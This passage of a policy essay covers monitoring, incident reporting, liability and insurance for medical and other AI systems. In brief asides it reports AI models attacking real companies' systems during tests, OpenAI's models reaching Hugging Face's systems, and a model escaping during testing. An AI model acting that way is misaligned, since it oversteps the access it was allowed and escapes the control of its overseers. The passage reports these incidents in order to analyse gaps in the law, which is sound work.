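The agreement originally let Doctronic move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 191 drugs on its list. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Even with no errors, 250 prescriptions only put the error rate for that group below about 1.2%, but a separate count for each group is much better than assuming that a good record on one kind of drug carries over to another.

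In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill is a chance to reassess the patient, and that without reassessment patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state continued the pilot, with a clinician still authorising every refill, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. The board's AI working group now reviews proposals before approval.

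The board's argument about slow harm is a good one, because people don't usually file an incident report when a patient has spent a year on a drug that no longer suits her. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measurements for later. Putting safety first is understandable, but the state can't judge whether a small risk is worth taking until it knows what patients gain.

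### What to monitor

A hospital with a sepsis alert could track four kinds of information:

| What to track | Example | How soon it can reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with a missing blood count | Same day |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients | Within days |
| Staff response | Share of alerts that nurses dismiss | Within weeks |
| Outcomes | Share of sepsis cases flagged before treatment | Weeks or months |

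Tracking inputs gives the earliest warning. If a laboratory starts reporting a result in different units, the hospital can see the typical value change a thousandfold long before it has enough sepsis cases to measure the alert's accuracy. The hospital also needs to track outcomes, broken down by ward and patient group, because a change in inputs doesn't prove that the alert has become worse, and the alert can become worse even when its inputs look unchanged.

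A hospital that rents a general-purpose model should also rerun a fixed set of old cases every week. If the answers change more than they normally do between runs, the supplier may have changed the model without telling the hospital.

### Telling drift from chance

Accuracy varies from month to month even when nothing is wrong. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that a COVID-19 diagnostic system had an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks, but that it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. Whether this variation reflects real change depends on how many patients each figure covers.

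Suppose an alert caught 60% of sepsis cases in its trial, and the hospital sees 100 cases a month. If the alert hasn't changed, the typical monthly variation is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

A month at 52% is therefore unremarkable. The hospital could investigate whenever the figure falls below about 45%, which is three times the typical variation below 60%. That would produce very few false alarms, but if the true rate fell to 50%, the hospital would take five or six months on average to notice.

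It can notice sooner by adding up the shortfalls. Each month it takes the gap below 60%, subtracts an allowance of 5 points for ordinary bad luck, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. It investigates when the total passes 12:

| Month | Cases caught | Gap minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 49% | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 51% | 4 | 13 |

Together these months set off an alarm, though none is bad enough to do so by itself. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum chart, and factories have used it since the 1950s. With these settings, the hospital would usually notice a drop to 50% in about three months and would get a false alarm only once in several decades.

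The method needs enough cases. At a small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month, results typically vary by about 15 points, so detecting the same decline could take years. The hospital would do better to pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same model, while continuing to monitor its own inputs.

### When the advice changes the outcome

The more cases of sepsis staff prevent by responding to an alert, the less accurate the alert appears. Suppose it fires for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If staff respond to every alert and prevent half of those cases, only 100 patients develop sepsis. The hospital will count the 100 prevented cases as false alarms, so the alert will appear to have been right 10% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

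Retraining on those records can make the model worse. It would learn that patients with these symptoms usually do well, without learning that they did well because somebody treated them.

The cleanest way to measure the alert's true precision is to hide a random 10% of the alerts. About 20 of the 100 patients affected would develop sepsis, so the hospital would estimate the precision at 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. But some of those patients could die because their doctors weren't warned. An ethics committee might allow this for patients with borderline scores, if nobody knows whether an alert helps them, but it shouldn't allow it for patients the model rates as very sick.

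A safer but less exact method is to have doctors who can't see the scores read a sample of records and judge whether each patient showed signs of infection when the alert fired. A hospital that is still introducing the system can also switch it on ward by ward in random order and compare the wards that have it with those that don't yet. It has to plan this before the launch, because once every ward has the system there is no comparison group.

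### Few medical devices have a monitoring study

Developers in the United States have rarely planned this kind of work. A 2024 review cited by Konrad and colleagues found that only 62 of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices (9%) had documents containing a prospective study for monitoring after release. The figure may understate how much monitoring happens, because a hospital can monitor a device without the developer's documents mentioning it.

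The review now covers less than half of the market, as *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026. A census more recent than the review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers devices authorised up to December 2025. It counts a different kind of evidence, so it can't show whether the 9% has improved, but it gives little sign that developers have become more interested in measuring patient outcomes.

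Hospital monitoring of AI is incomplete. In 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it, and most of those did not check continuously for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Part of the problem is that each party can assume another is responsible. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the lack of clearly assigned duties an "accountability vacuum" and proposes naming who monitors a clinical system and who investigates when it fails. A hospital can assign these duties in its purchase contract.

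### Approving changes in advance

Monitoring helps little if the developer can't fix the problems they find. A significant change to a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA. This process works for a hip implant but is slow for a model that needs retraining every few months.

Since 2022, American law has allowed a developer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the developer specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

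A plan for a sepsis alert might allow retraining every quarter on recent patients. The developer would test each new version on 2,000 patients kept out of training and release it only if the share of sepsis cases it caught was no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. But ten updates, each one point worse than the last, can make the alert ten points worse without breaking the plan. The developer should therefore compare every new version with the one the FDA originally authorised.

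*From Bench to Bedside* says the rules for these plans are "by no means settled". It also quotes draft guidance from 2025 in which the FDA says manufacturers "should" have a plan for monitoring performance after release, but draft guidance isn't binding. A legislature that wanted to close the monitoring gap could make a monitoring plan a condition of authorisation, at least for developers that want to change their models without seeking authorisation again.

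Advance approval works only when the developer can predict the change. If a company replaces the general-purpose model behind a medical chatbot, it can't list in advance everything the new model will do differently, so it should treat the replacement as a new system and return to the first stage.

### Deciding when to switch it off

The decision to withdraw a system is easiest before anyone depends on it. Later, the hospital has paid for it, staff rely on it (as they did on Epic's alerts), and the executive who chose it has a reputation to protect.

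Konrad and colleagues would have an organisation document its thresholds, the incidents that trigger action, who decides, and how long it takes to act after a breach. For a sepsis alert, the hospital might adopt rules like these:

| Trigger | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A key laboratory result is missing for over 5% of patients | The duty manager switches off the alert and tells the wards | Same day |
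| The running total passes 12 | The AI committee investigates | Two weeks |
| Staff link a death to the alert | The medical director suspends it pending an outside review | Same day |
| The committee confirms that accuracy has fallen and the developer can't fix it | The medical director withdraws it | One month |

Putting the numbers in writing matters more than their exact values. Utah's automatic return to full physician review is a good model because it takes effect without anyone having to argue for it. The hospital also needs to keep its old procedure up to date and practise it, so that staff can work without the system.

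Some systems can't be withdrawn. Once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can release a better version but can't recall the copies, so any conditions for release have to be enforced before publication.

### Reporting incidents

A hospital that finds a fault can protect its own patients, but other hospitals learn about it only if someone tells them. Incident-reporting rules are meant to ensure that someone does. They differ a good deal in who must report and how quickly:

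| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's clinical pilots | The company | Severe adverse events, critical failures, data breaches | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
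| US vehicle crash order, as amended in June 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes with the system in use up to 30 seconds before | 5 days for serious crashes |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | Usually 30 days |
| EU AI Act, not yet applicable | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread harm |

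The EU already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. The vehicle order has the best definition, because a company must report a serious crash whether or not it thinks the software was to blame. California's definition is much narrower and covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The Claude models' attacks on real companies during tests aren't known to have injured anyone, so California might not have required a report.

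A reporting deadline also has no effect until somebody discovers the incident. Anthropic found those attacks only after OpenAI disclosed similar ones. A developer that never monitors for incidents can go for years without missing a deadline, so developers need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report.

The FDA's system for reporting problems with medical devices doesn't suit AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found that much of the information was missing, vague or misleading. The database has no information about some of the main risks, such as training data that doesn't represent the patients doctors use the device on. A hospital will report an infusion pump that catches fire, but if a model misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may have nothing to report until the patient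 falls ill, or even after that.

Low numbers in such a database are therefore hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, which may be because the AI devices are safer or because their failures are harder to see.

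### Whether reporting should come first

Guha and colleagues propose that governments require incident reports before they regulate heavily. Stanford HAI's summary of their argument, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), claims that these reports and government-supervised outside audits would let officials learn about risks and check what companies say without drastically more staff. A regulator can require reports about a model it doesn't understand, as long as the rules define the harm to be reported. The reports may also reveal failures that no tester thought to look for.

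This is convincing for driverless cars, because anyone can recognise a crash. It is weaker for credit and bail, where a wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one. Interpreting incident reports also requires knowing how often people used the system. Ten incidents may be reassuring if doctors used a tool a million times, but they are alarming if doctors used it a thousand times. A reporting law should therefore require developers to disclose how much people use each system.

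The main objection is that officials learn about a danger from people it has already harmed. That may be acceptable for an acne cream if the first stage is small and the harm is treatable, but not for a product that could kill thousands in a single failure. Staged release has the same problem, because it limits harm only when the harm grows with the number of users. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one of the first hundred users may be enough to cause a disaster.

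American pilots have reported near misses confidentially since the 1970s, so airlines can fix a confusing procedure before it causes a crash. AI developers could report dangerous behaviour during tests in the same way, even when nobody was hurt. These reports would be useful well before a disaster, but only for dangers that give some warning.

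## Liability and insurance when harm occurs

An incident report may protect future patients, but a patient who has already been injured usually needs a lawsuit or an insurance claim to get compensation. Liability rules appeal to people who doubt that regulators can judge AI systems in advance. But in court, the injured person normally has to show what went wrong, and they tend to know less about the system than anyone else involved.

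### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a man dies of sepsis in a hospital whose sepsis alert never fired, and his family sues the company that developed the alert. The family generally has to prove that the company was at fault or its product was defective, that the fault or defect caused his death, and that the law compensates the kind of loss they suffered.

To prove fault, the family of a patient whom an AI alert missed has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which means identifying something it should have done differently. An engineer can take apart a failed infusion pump and find the worn valve, but an expert who examines an opaque model may be unable to connect the miss to any decision the developers made. She can confirm that the model missed this patient, but every model misses some patients. If the family can sue over a defect instead, they don't have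 to show carelessness, but they do have to show that the alert was less safe than it should have been. Many American courts also expect them to describe a reasonable alternative design, which is hard when a retrained version might have caught this patient and missed two others.

To win damages for a sepsis death, a family must show that a defect in the model caused it to miss an alert and that the missing alert caused the death. The model's opacity makes the first link hard to prove, but the family may be unable to prove the second even if the model is perfectly readable. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 sepsis patients die without an early alert and 90 die with one. An alert would then have saved ten of the 100 who died, but no family can prove that theirs was one of the ten. American civil courts usually ask whether the defect more likely than not caused the injury, and here the probability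 is only 10%. Some American states let patients sue for a lost chance of recovery. Each family would then get about a tenth of full damages, and the developer would pay roughly what it would owe for ten deaths.

Damage is easy to prove when someone dies, but harder to prove when a faulty model rejects a loan applicant. The applicant may never learn that the model was faulty, and many laws provide little or no compensation for purely financial loss.

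### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone on board to stop it drifting loose. He proposed a formula that law students still learn. In its modern form, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm that it would remove, and L is the size of the harm.

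Say a developer could spend $40,000 on extra safeguards against an error that would do $5 million of harm. If the safeguards would cut the probability of the error by 2 percentage points, they prevent an expected loss of

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

and the developer is negligent if it doesn't pay for them. If they would cut the probability by only 0.1 points, the expected loss is $5,000, and a sensible developer would save its money. The break-even point is 0.8 points. When nobody can narrow the figure beyond "somewhere between 0.1 and 2", the formula gives no answer. Each side can hire an honest expert who supports it, and since the family has the burden of proof, the developer will tend to win.

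Negligence law can also reward a developer for not finding out. Imagine that a $10,000 study would reveal whether the true figure is 0.1 or 2, and that the two are equally likely. Without the study, the best choice is to buy the safeguards for $40,000, because they prevent an average loss of $52,500. With the study, the developer buys them only if they are worth having:

$10,000 + ½ × $40,000 + ½ × $5,000 = $32,500

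The study therefore saves $7,500 on average, counting the harm to patients as a cost. But a developer has a reason to skip it, because the study may prove that the safeguards were necessary, and without it the family has no evidence to show the court. A judge can treat skipping the study as negligence in itself, but the family then has to show that the study was worth doing.

### Negligence and strict liability compared

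Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system causes whether or not it took care. It therefore gains nothing from ignorance, and the $10,000 study is worth buying. Only the developer, not the court, needs to know P, and it is in a much better position than a jury to find out.

The two rules also differ in who bears the losses that remain after every reasonable precaution. Suppose a careful developer's system still seriously injures one patient in 50,000, and each injury causes a $5 million loss. Under negligence, the injured patients bear that loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays an average of $100 per patient, which it will presumably add to the price, and a hospital that gets less than $100 of extra benefit per patient from the system will stop using it. That is a good result if the hospital's alternative is safer.

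Strict liability applied only to AI could make medical care worse by pushing hospitals back to human doctors, who may often be less accurate. A system that saves 20 patients for every two it harms would cost its developer $10 million in damages, with no reduction for the 20 it saved, while doctors don't pay for patients they harm without negligence. This concern is weaker for a product such as a driverless delivery robot, which mostly endangers people who get no benefit from it.

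Strict liability also works poorly against a company that can't fully pay for the harm it causes. A start-up with $3 million in assets can lose only $3 million, so it has less reason to prevent a $5 million injury, and its victim won't receive the full amount. A large developer can spread the cost of occasional injuries over many customers, but a single injury can bankrupt a small firm, even one that did nothing wrong.

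### Other ways to shift the cost

Lawmakers have several other options, most of which they can combine with negligence or strict liability:

| Remedy | Effect on care | Effect on victims | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of fault, defect or causation | Developers have a reason to keep good records | The defendant has to disprove part of the case | Disproving it takes expensive experts |
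| Safe harbour for testing or disclosure | Developers do what is on the list | They may lose their claim | Helpful if the list is cheap to follow |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risks | Very large risks start to matter to the developer | A few receive far more than their loss | Most couldn't pay |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on how well insurers judge risk | There is money to collect | A high premium may keep them out |

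Legal presumptions put the burden of proof on the party with the evidence. When neither side has evidence of whether a model's flaw caused an injury, the presumption decides who loses. There is a good argument that the developer should lose in such cases, because it chose to sell something it couldn't explain.

A safe harbour protects a developer from some or all lawsuits if it completes specified tests or publishes specified information. These requirements have to be written before accidents reveal what they missed. Epic's first sepsis model would probably have satisfied a rule requiring good results on held-out records, and Michigan's patients would then have lost their claims because of a test that missed the problem. A narrower safe harbour that exempts developers only from punitive damages seems better. Developers would still owe ordinary compensation, so the rule would reward testing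 without leaving patients uncompensated when the tests turn out to be inadequate.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for. A developer worth $10 billion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster can lose at most $10 billion, so the remaining $90 billion doesn't affect its decisions. That ignored part has an expected cost of

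0.001 × $90 billion = $90 million

Weil would have courts collect the missing $90 million earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10, the court would add $900 million in punitive damages when one occurs, which makes the developer's expected payment $90 million.

The idea is clever because it acts before the disaster, while the company still has money. But the court has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the right award is $9 million, so the proposal has the same uncertainty problem as the Hand formula, on a larger scale. American law would also have to change, since courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards should exceed nine times the compensation. Developers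 would also be less willing to report minor accidents voluntarily if they faced awards that large.

Compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for drivers, would cover damages that a developer can't afford to pay. An insurer can also insist on tests before it sells a policy, and can charge careless developers more. But to set the right premium, it needs to know P. For the $5 million error, a fair premium could be between $5,000 and $100,000, and a cautious insurer will charge close to $100,000. A developer whose real risk is at the low end would then pay up to 20 times the fair premium. If no insurer will offer a policy, compulsory insurance becomes a ban, which may be appropriate for a system that could cause mass casualties but would needlessly keep a good sepsis alert out of use.

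### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon make these claims considerably easier. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product. The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain the law and guide courts in applying it, treat AI developers as manufacturers and include software that customers use over the internet. A large enough software update, or continuous learning by the system, can count as putting a new product on the market, so some older systems will come under the new rules too.

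Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove fault but does have to prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive is therefore less strict than pure strict liability. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, courts must consider whether it failed to serve that purpose. A sepsis alert seems to be such a product, but a court would still have to decide how many misses the public should expect from an alert that catches 60% of cases. Listing the limitations in the manual doesn't by itself make an unsafe product acceptable.

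The directive makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. Once an injured person shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking a legally required log of its operation. The Digital Omnibus weakened this second presumption for now by delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, since developers can't break those rules before they apply.

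The most important provision for black-box AI applies when a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The injured person then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The developer can still try to rebut the resulting presumption.

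The sepsis patient's family would still face a statistical problem. If they prove a defect, the court should presume that it caused the death, because such a death is typical of what happens when a sepsis alert fails. The developer would reply that an alert would have prevented only one in ten such deaths. That is a strong rebuttal, and the family could not answer it by showing how the model works.

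Developers also have a defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The recitals suggest that this doesn't excuse every flaw in a neural network, since they state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The defence also covers the whole period in which the developer controls the product, including by supplying updates, so a developer that learns of a flaw a year after release can't rely on what it knew at the start. European courts will have to settle how these provisions fit together.

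The directive helps small companies in two ways. A large manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover damages from that firm, although the victim can still sue the small firm. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that puts such software into a commercial product is responsible for the result.

### Losses the directive leaves out

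The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. A patient harmed by a faulty sepsis alert can therefore claim, but a borrower wrongly refused a loan or an applicant rejected by hiring software because of her sex can't. The directive doesn't list time in prison because of a faulty risk score either. These people have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, and most will have to prove their case without the new presumptions.

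A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company was not at fault, but this liability will not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for lawsuits based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts demand evidence from AI providers, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions. That presumption would have connected the defendant's fault to the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to establish the fault and show that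 the output harmed her. A rejected borrower would have had a better chance of winning but would not have had an easy case.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October. American criticism of European regulation may have influenced the decision, but the European Parliament's own internal market committee had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

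The argument resumed on 22 October 2026, when the European Parliament debated AI governance. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, told MEPs that national governments had been reluctant and that the AI Act and the new product rules already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, answers that a fine can punish a company without compensating the victim.

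Benifei is right that the AI Act is no substitute. The recent attacks by AI agents during testing show another gap in the law. When OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, the victim was a company, and the product directive compensates only people. The directive also covers only products already on the market or in service, which may not include a model that escapes during a test. Partly for this reason, the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers development and testing. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

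### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so most cases depend on state law. Courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but other courts don't have to follow that decision.

The most detailed federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise the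 court would dismiss the deployer from the case, unless the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then have to pay in the developer's place and try to recover the money later.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin argues that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. It also quotes a provision making developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care". Claims under that provision would again face the difficulty of applying the Hand formula, so the bill may do less for victims of opaque systems than either side expects. The bill would also cover harm that happened before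 it became law, which could compensate earlier victims but wouldn't change how much care developers had taken.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, by contrast, would give developers immunity from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided that the developers publish a model card and other specifications. The professional would remain responsible for using the product properly. This safe harbour would protect developers in return for documents that a busy doctor is unlikely to read.

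Neither bill had moved beyond its introduction by mid-June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Several more proposals followed the testing incidents:

- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in both civil and criminal law, for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
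- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- Senators have discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

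The last idea would make developers justify their precautions before anyone is hurt, which the Hand formula can't do. The drawback is that the same draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What insurers will cover

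Most existing insurance policies don't mention AI, so a hospital and its insurer might disagree about whether a general policy covers an injury caused by a chatbot. Some insurers are now removing the doubt by refusing to cover harm caused by AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to almost any use of AI.

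Insurers are used to paying for independent accidents. If one hospital in a thousand has a fire each year, an insurer can predict its costs fairly well. If a thousand hospitals use the same model and an update breaks it, they may all claim in the same week. An insurer that can't tell whether a model has such a flaw has good reason not to offer coverage, even if it thinks the average risk is low.

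Whether an exclusion applies depends on its exact wording. An exclusion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or similar content) would probably apply to a chatbot that drafts discharge letters but not to a sepsis score. A broad exclusion could apply to both. Before signing a contract with a developer, a hospital should ask its own insurer in writing whether its policies cover injuries involving that system. It should also ask the developer for proof of insurance, because a developer's promise to pay for any harm is worth little if the developer has neither insurance nor money.

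One specialist insurance policy, which the start-up Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, pays for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy usefully complements monitoring, since someone has to measure the decline before anyone can claim for it. It would not pay out when a tool that performs as well as expected harms a patient.

### Dividing the blame between doctor, hospital and developer

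Liability is harder to assign in medical cases than in the simple example of the silent alert because several parties have usually made mistakes. Consider a patient who loses both legs to sepsis. The developer had released an update that made its alert less reliable for people on dialysis, and the hospital had stopped its monthly checks. The alert fired late, and a doctor who had seen 40 false alarms that week dismissed it.

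The doctor is the easiest party to sue. The patient has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently, and another doctor can testify to that without knowing anything about the model. The record also shows any alert that the doctor ignored. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Doctors who know this have a reason to follow the AI against their own judgement. But following bad advice isn't a reliable defence, because courts expect doctors to use their own judgement.

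As AI improves, doctors may also be sued for not using it. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner of tugboats that had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Courts give doctors more latitude and normally judge them by what other doctors do, so such lawsuits will probably come only once AI is routine in a specialty.

A hospital is liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, though many American doctors are independent contractors. The hospital can also be negligent itself, and here the patient has a good case because she doesn't need to understand the model to show that the hospital abandoned its checks. Proper monitoring gives the hospital evidence for its defence, but it also leaves a record of any warning the hospital failed to act on.

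The developer made the original mistake but is the hardest party to hold liable in an American court. It may argue that its software isn't a product and that it had to warn only the doctor, as the intermediary between it and the patient. If the device went through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, a 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks most claims under state law. Most AI devices have reached the market through a less demanding process, which limits the decision's effect. The developer's contract may also require the hospital to cover any damages the developer has to pay.

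If the court sets damages at $2 million and assigns 20% of the blame to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the developer, who pays depends heavily on the legal rule:

| Situation | Doctor | Hospital | Developer | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its own share | $0.4m | $0.6m | $1m | $2m |
| The same, but the developer is bankrupt | $0.4m | $0.6m | $0 | $1m |
| The developer is bankrupt and the hospital must cover its share | $0.4m | $1.6m | $0 | $2m |
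| The hospital has agreed to cover the developer's damages | $0.4m | $1.6m | $0 | $2m |
| The patient sues only the developer under the new EU directive | $0 | $0 | $2m | $2m |

In the last row, the directive doesn't let the developer reduce what it owes the patient because the doctor or the hospital also made mistakes, though national law may let it recover part of the money from them. A contract can't take away the patient's right to compensation from the developer, whereas in the fourth row a contract has moved the developer's whole share to the hospital. The AI LEAD Act would make a contract between the developer and the hospital unenforceable if it unreasonably limited liability.

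The EU directive also treats a hospital as a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use or substantially modifies a purchased model outside the original manufacturer's control. Epic lets hospitals retrain the second version of its sepsis model, so the retraining probably remains within Epic's control, but a hospital that rewrote the model without permission would take on the manufacturer's liability.

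Economists generally want each risk to fall on whoever can reduce it most cheaply. The developer can test an update on dialysis patients once on behalf of all hospitals. The hospital can keep up its monthly checks and choose a threshold that doesn't overwhelm staff with false alarms. The doctor can examine the patient but can do little about the quality of the alerts, and it makes no sense for her to carry the financial risk of a model she didn't choose.

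A reasonable rule would let the patient collect her full damages from the hospital, which she can easily identify and which normally has insurance. The hospital could then recover the developer's share, and the law would void any contract that prevented this. Unlike the patient, the hospital can demand the records of each update when it buys the system, and it knows which version was running that night. Smaller hospitals would still struggle to sue a large supplier, so they would need the kind of court-ordered disclosure that the EU directive gives to injured people.

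## What to require before a system's capabilities are understood

Lawsuits and insurance mostly deal with harm that has already happened. To prevent it, legislators have to write rules for models that even the developers don't fully understand. A rule written too early may target the wrong danger and hold back useful systems, while one written too late may follow a disaster. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, expected algorithms to develop so fast that legislators would go almost straight from "too soon" to "too late".

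The problem is worst for general-purpose models, because nobody has a complete list of what a new one can do.

### Why the usual rules are hard to apply

Guha and colleagues examined four kinds of rule that American legislators often propose. For each one they asked whether a method for complying exists (technical feasibility) and whether a public body could enforce it (institutional feasibility). They found obstacles of both kinds every time:

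| Rule | What developers must do | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give information to officials or the public | Some of it may be impossible to collect | Officials need expertise to check it |
| Registration | Tell the government which systems they have | The criteria may not match the risk | Officials may face too many systems and miss unregistered ones |
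| Licensing | Get permission first | Nobody has a standard for a model with no fixed task | Officials must approve, renew and revoke licences |
| Auditing | Let an outsider examine the system | Experts disagree about the criteria | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit |

A registration rule that covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would miss smaller models, which keep catching up with larger ones. Staffing was also a serious problem when Guha and colleagues wrote. The US Justice Department's programme for protecting civil rights from AI listed one attorney and had requested 24 full-time staff.

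Even a workable rule can target the wrong source of danger. In 2010, people feared that synthetic biology would let amateurs make deadly viruses at home, and the fear proved exaggerated. In 2023, MIT students spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four viruses that could cause a pandemic and explained how someone might obtain them. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia and argued that inspecting the laboratories willing to make dangerous viruses might do more good than restricting language models.

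The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's September 2026 system card. The point about laboratories still holds, because an amateur who wants to kill people needs the virus as well as the instructions.

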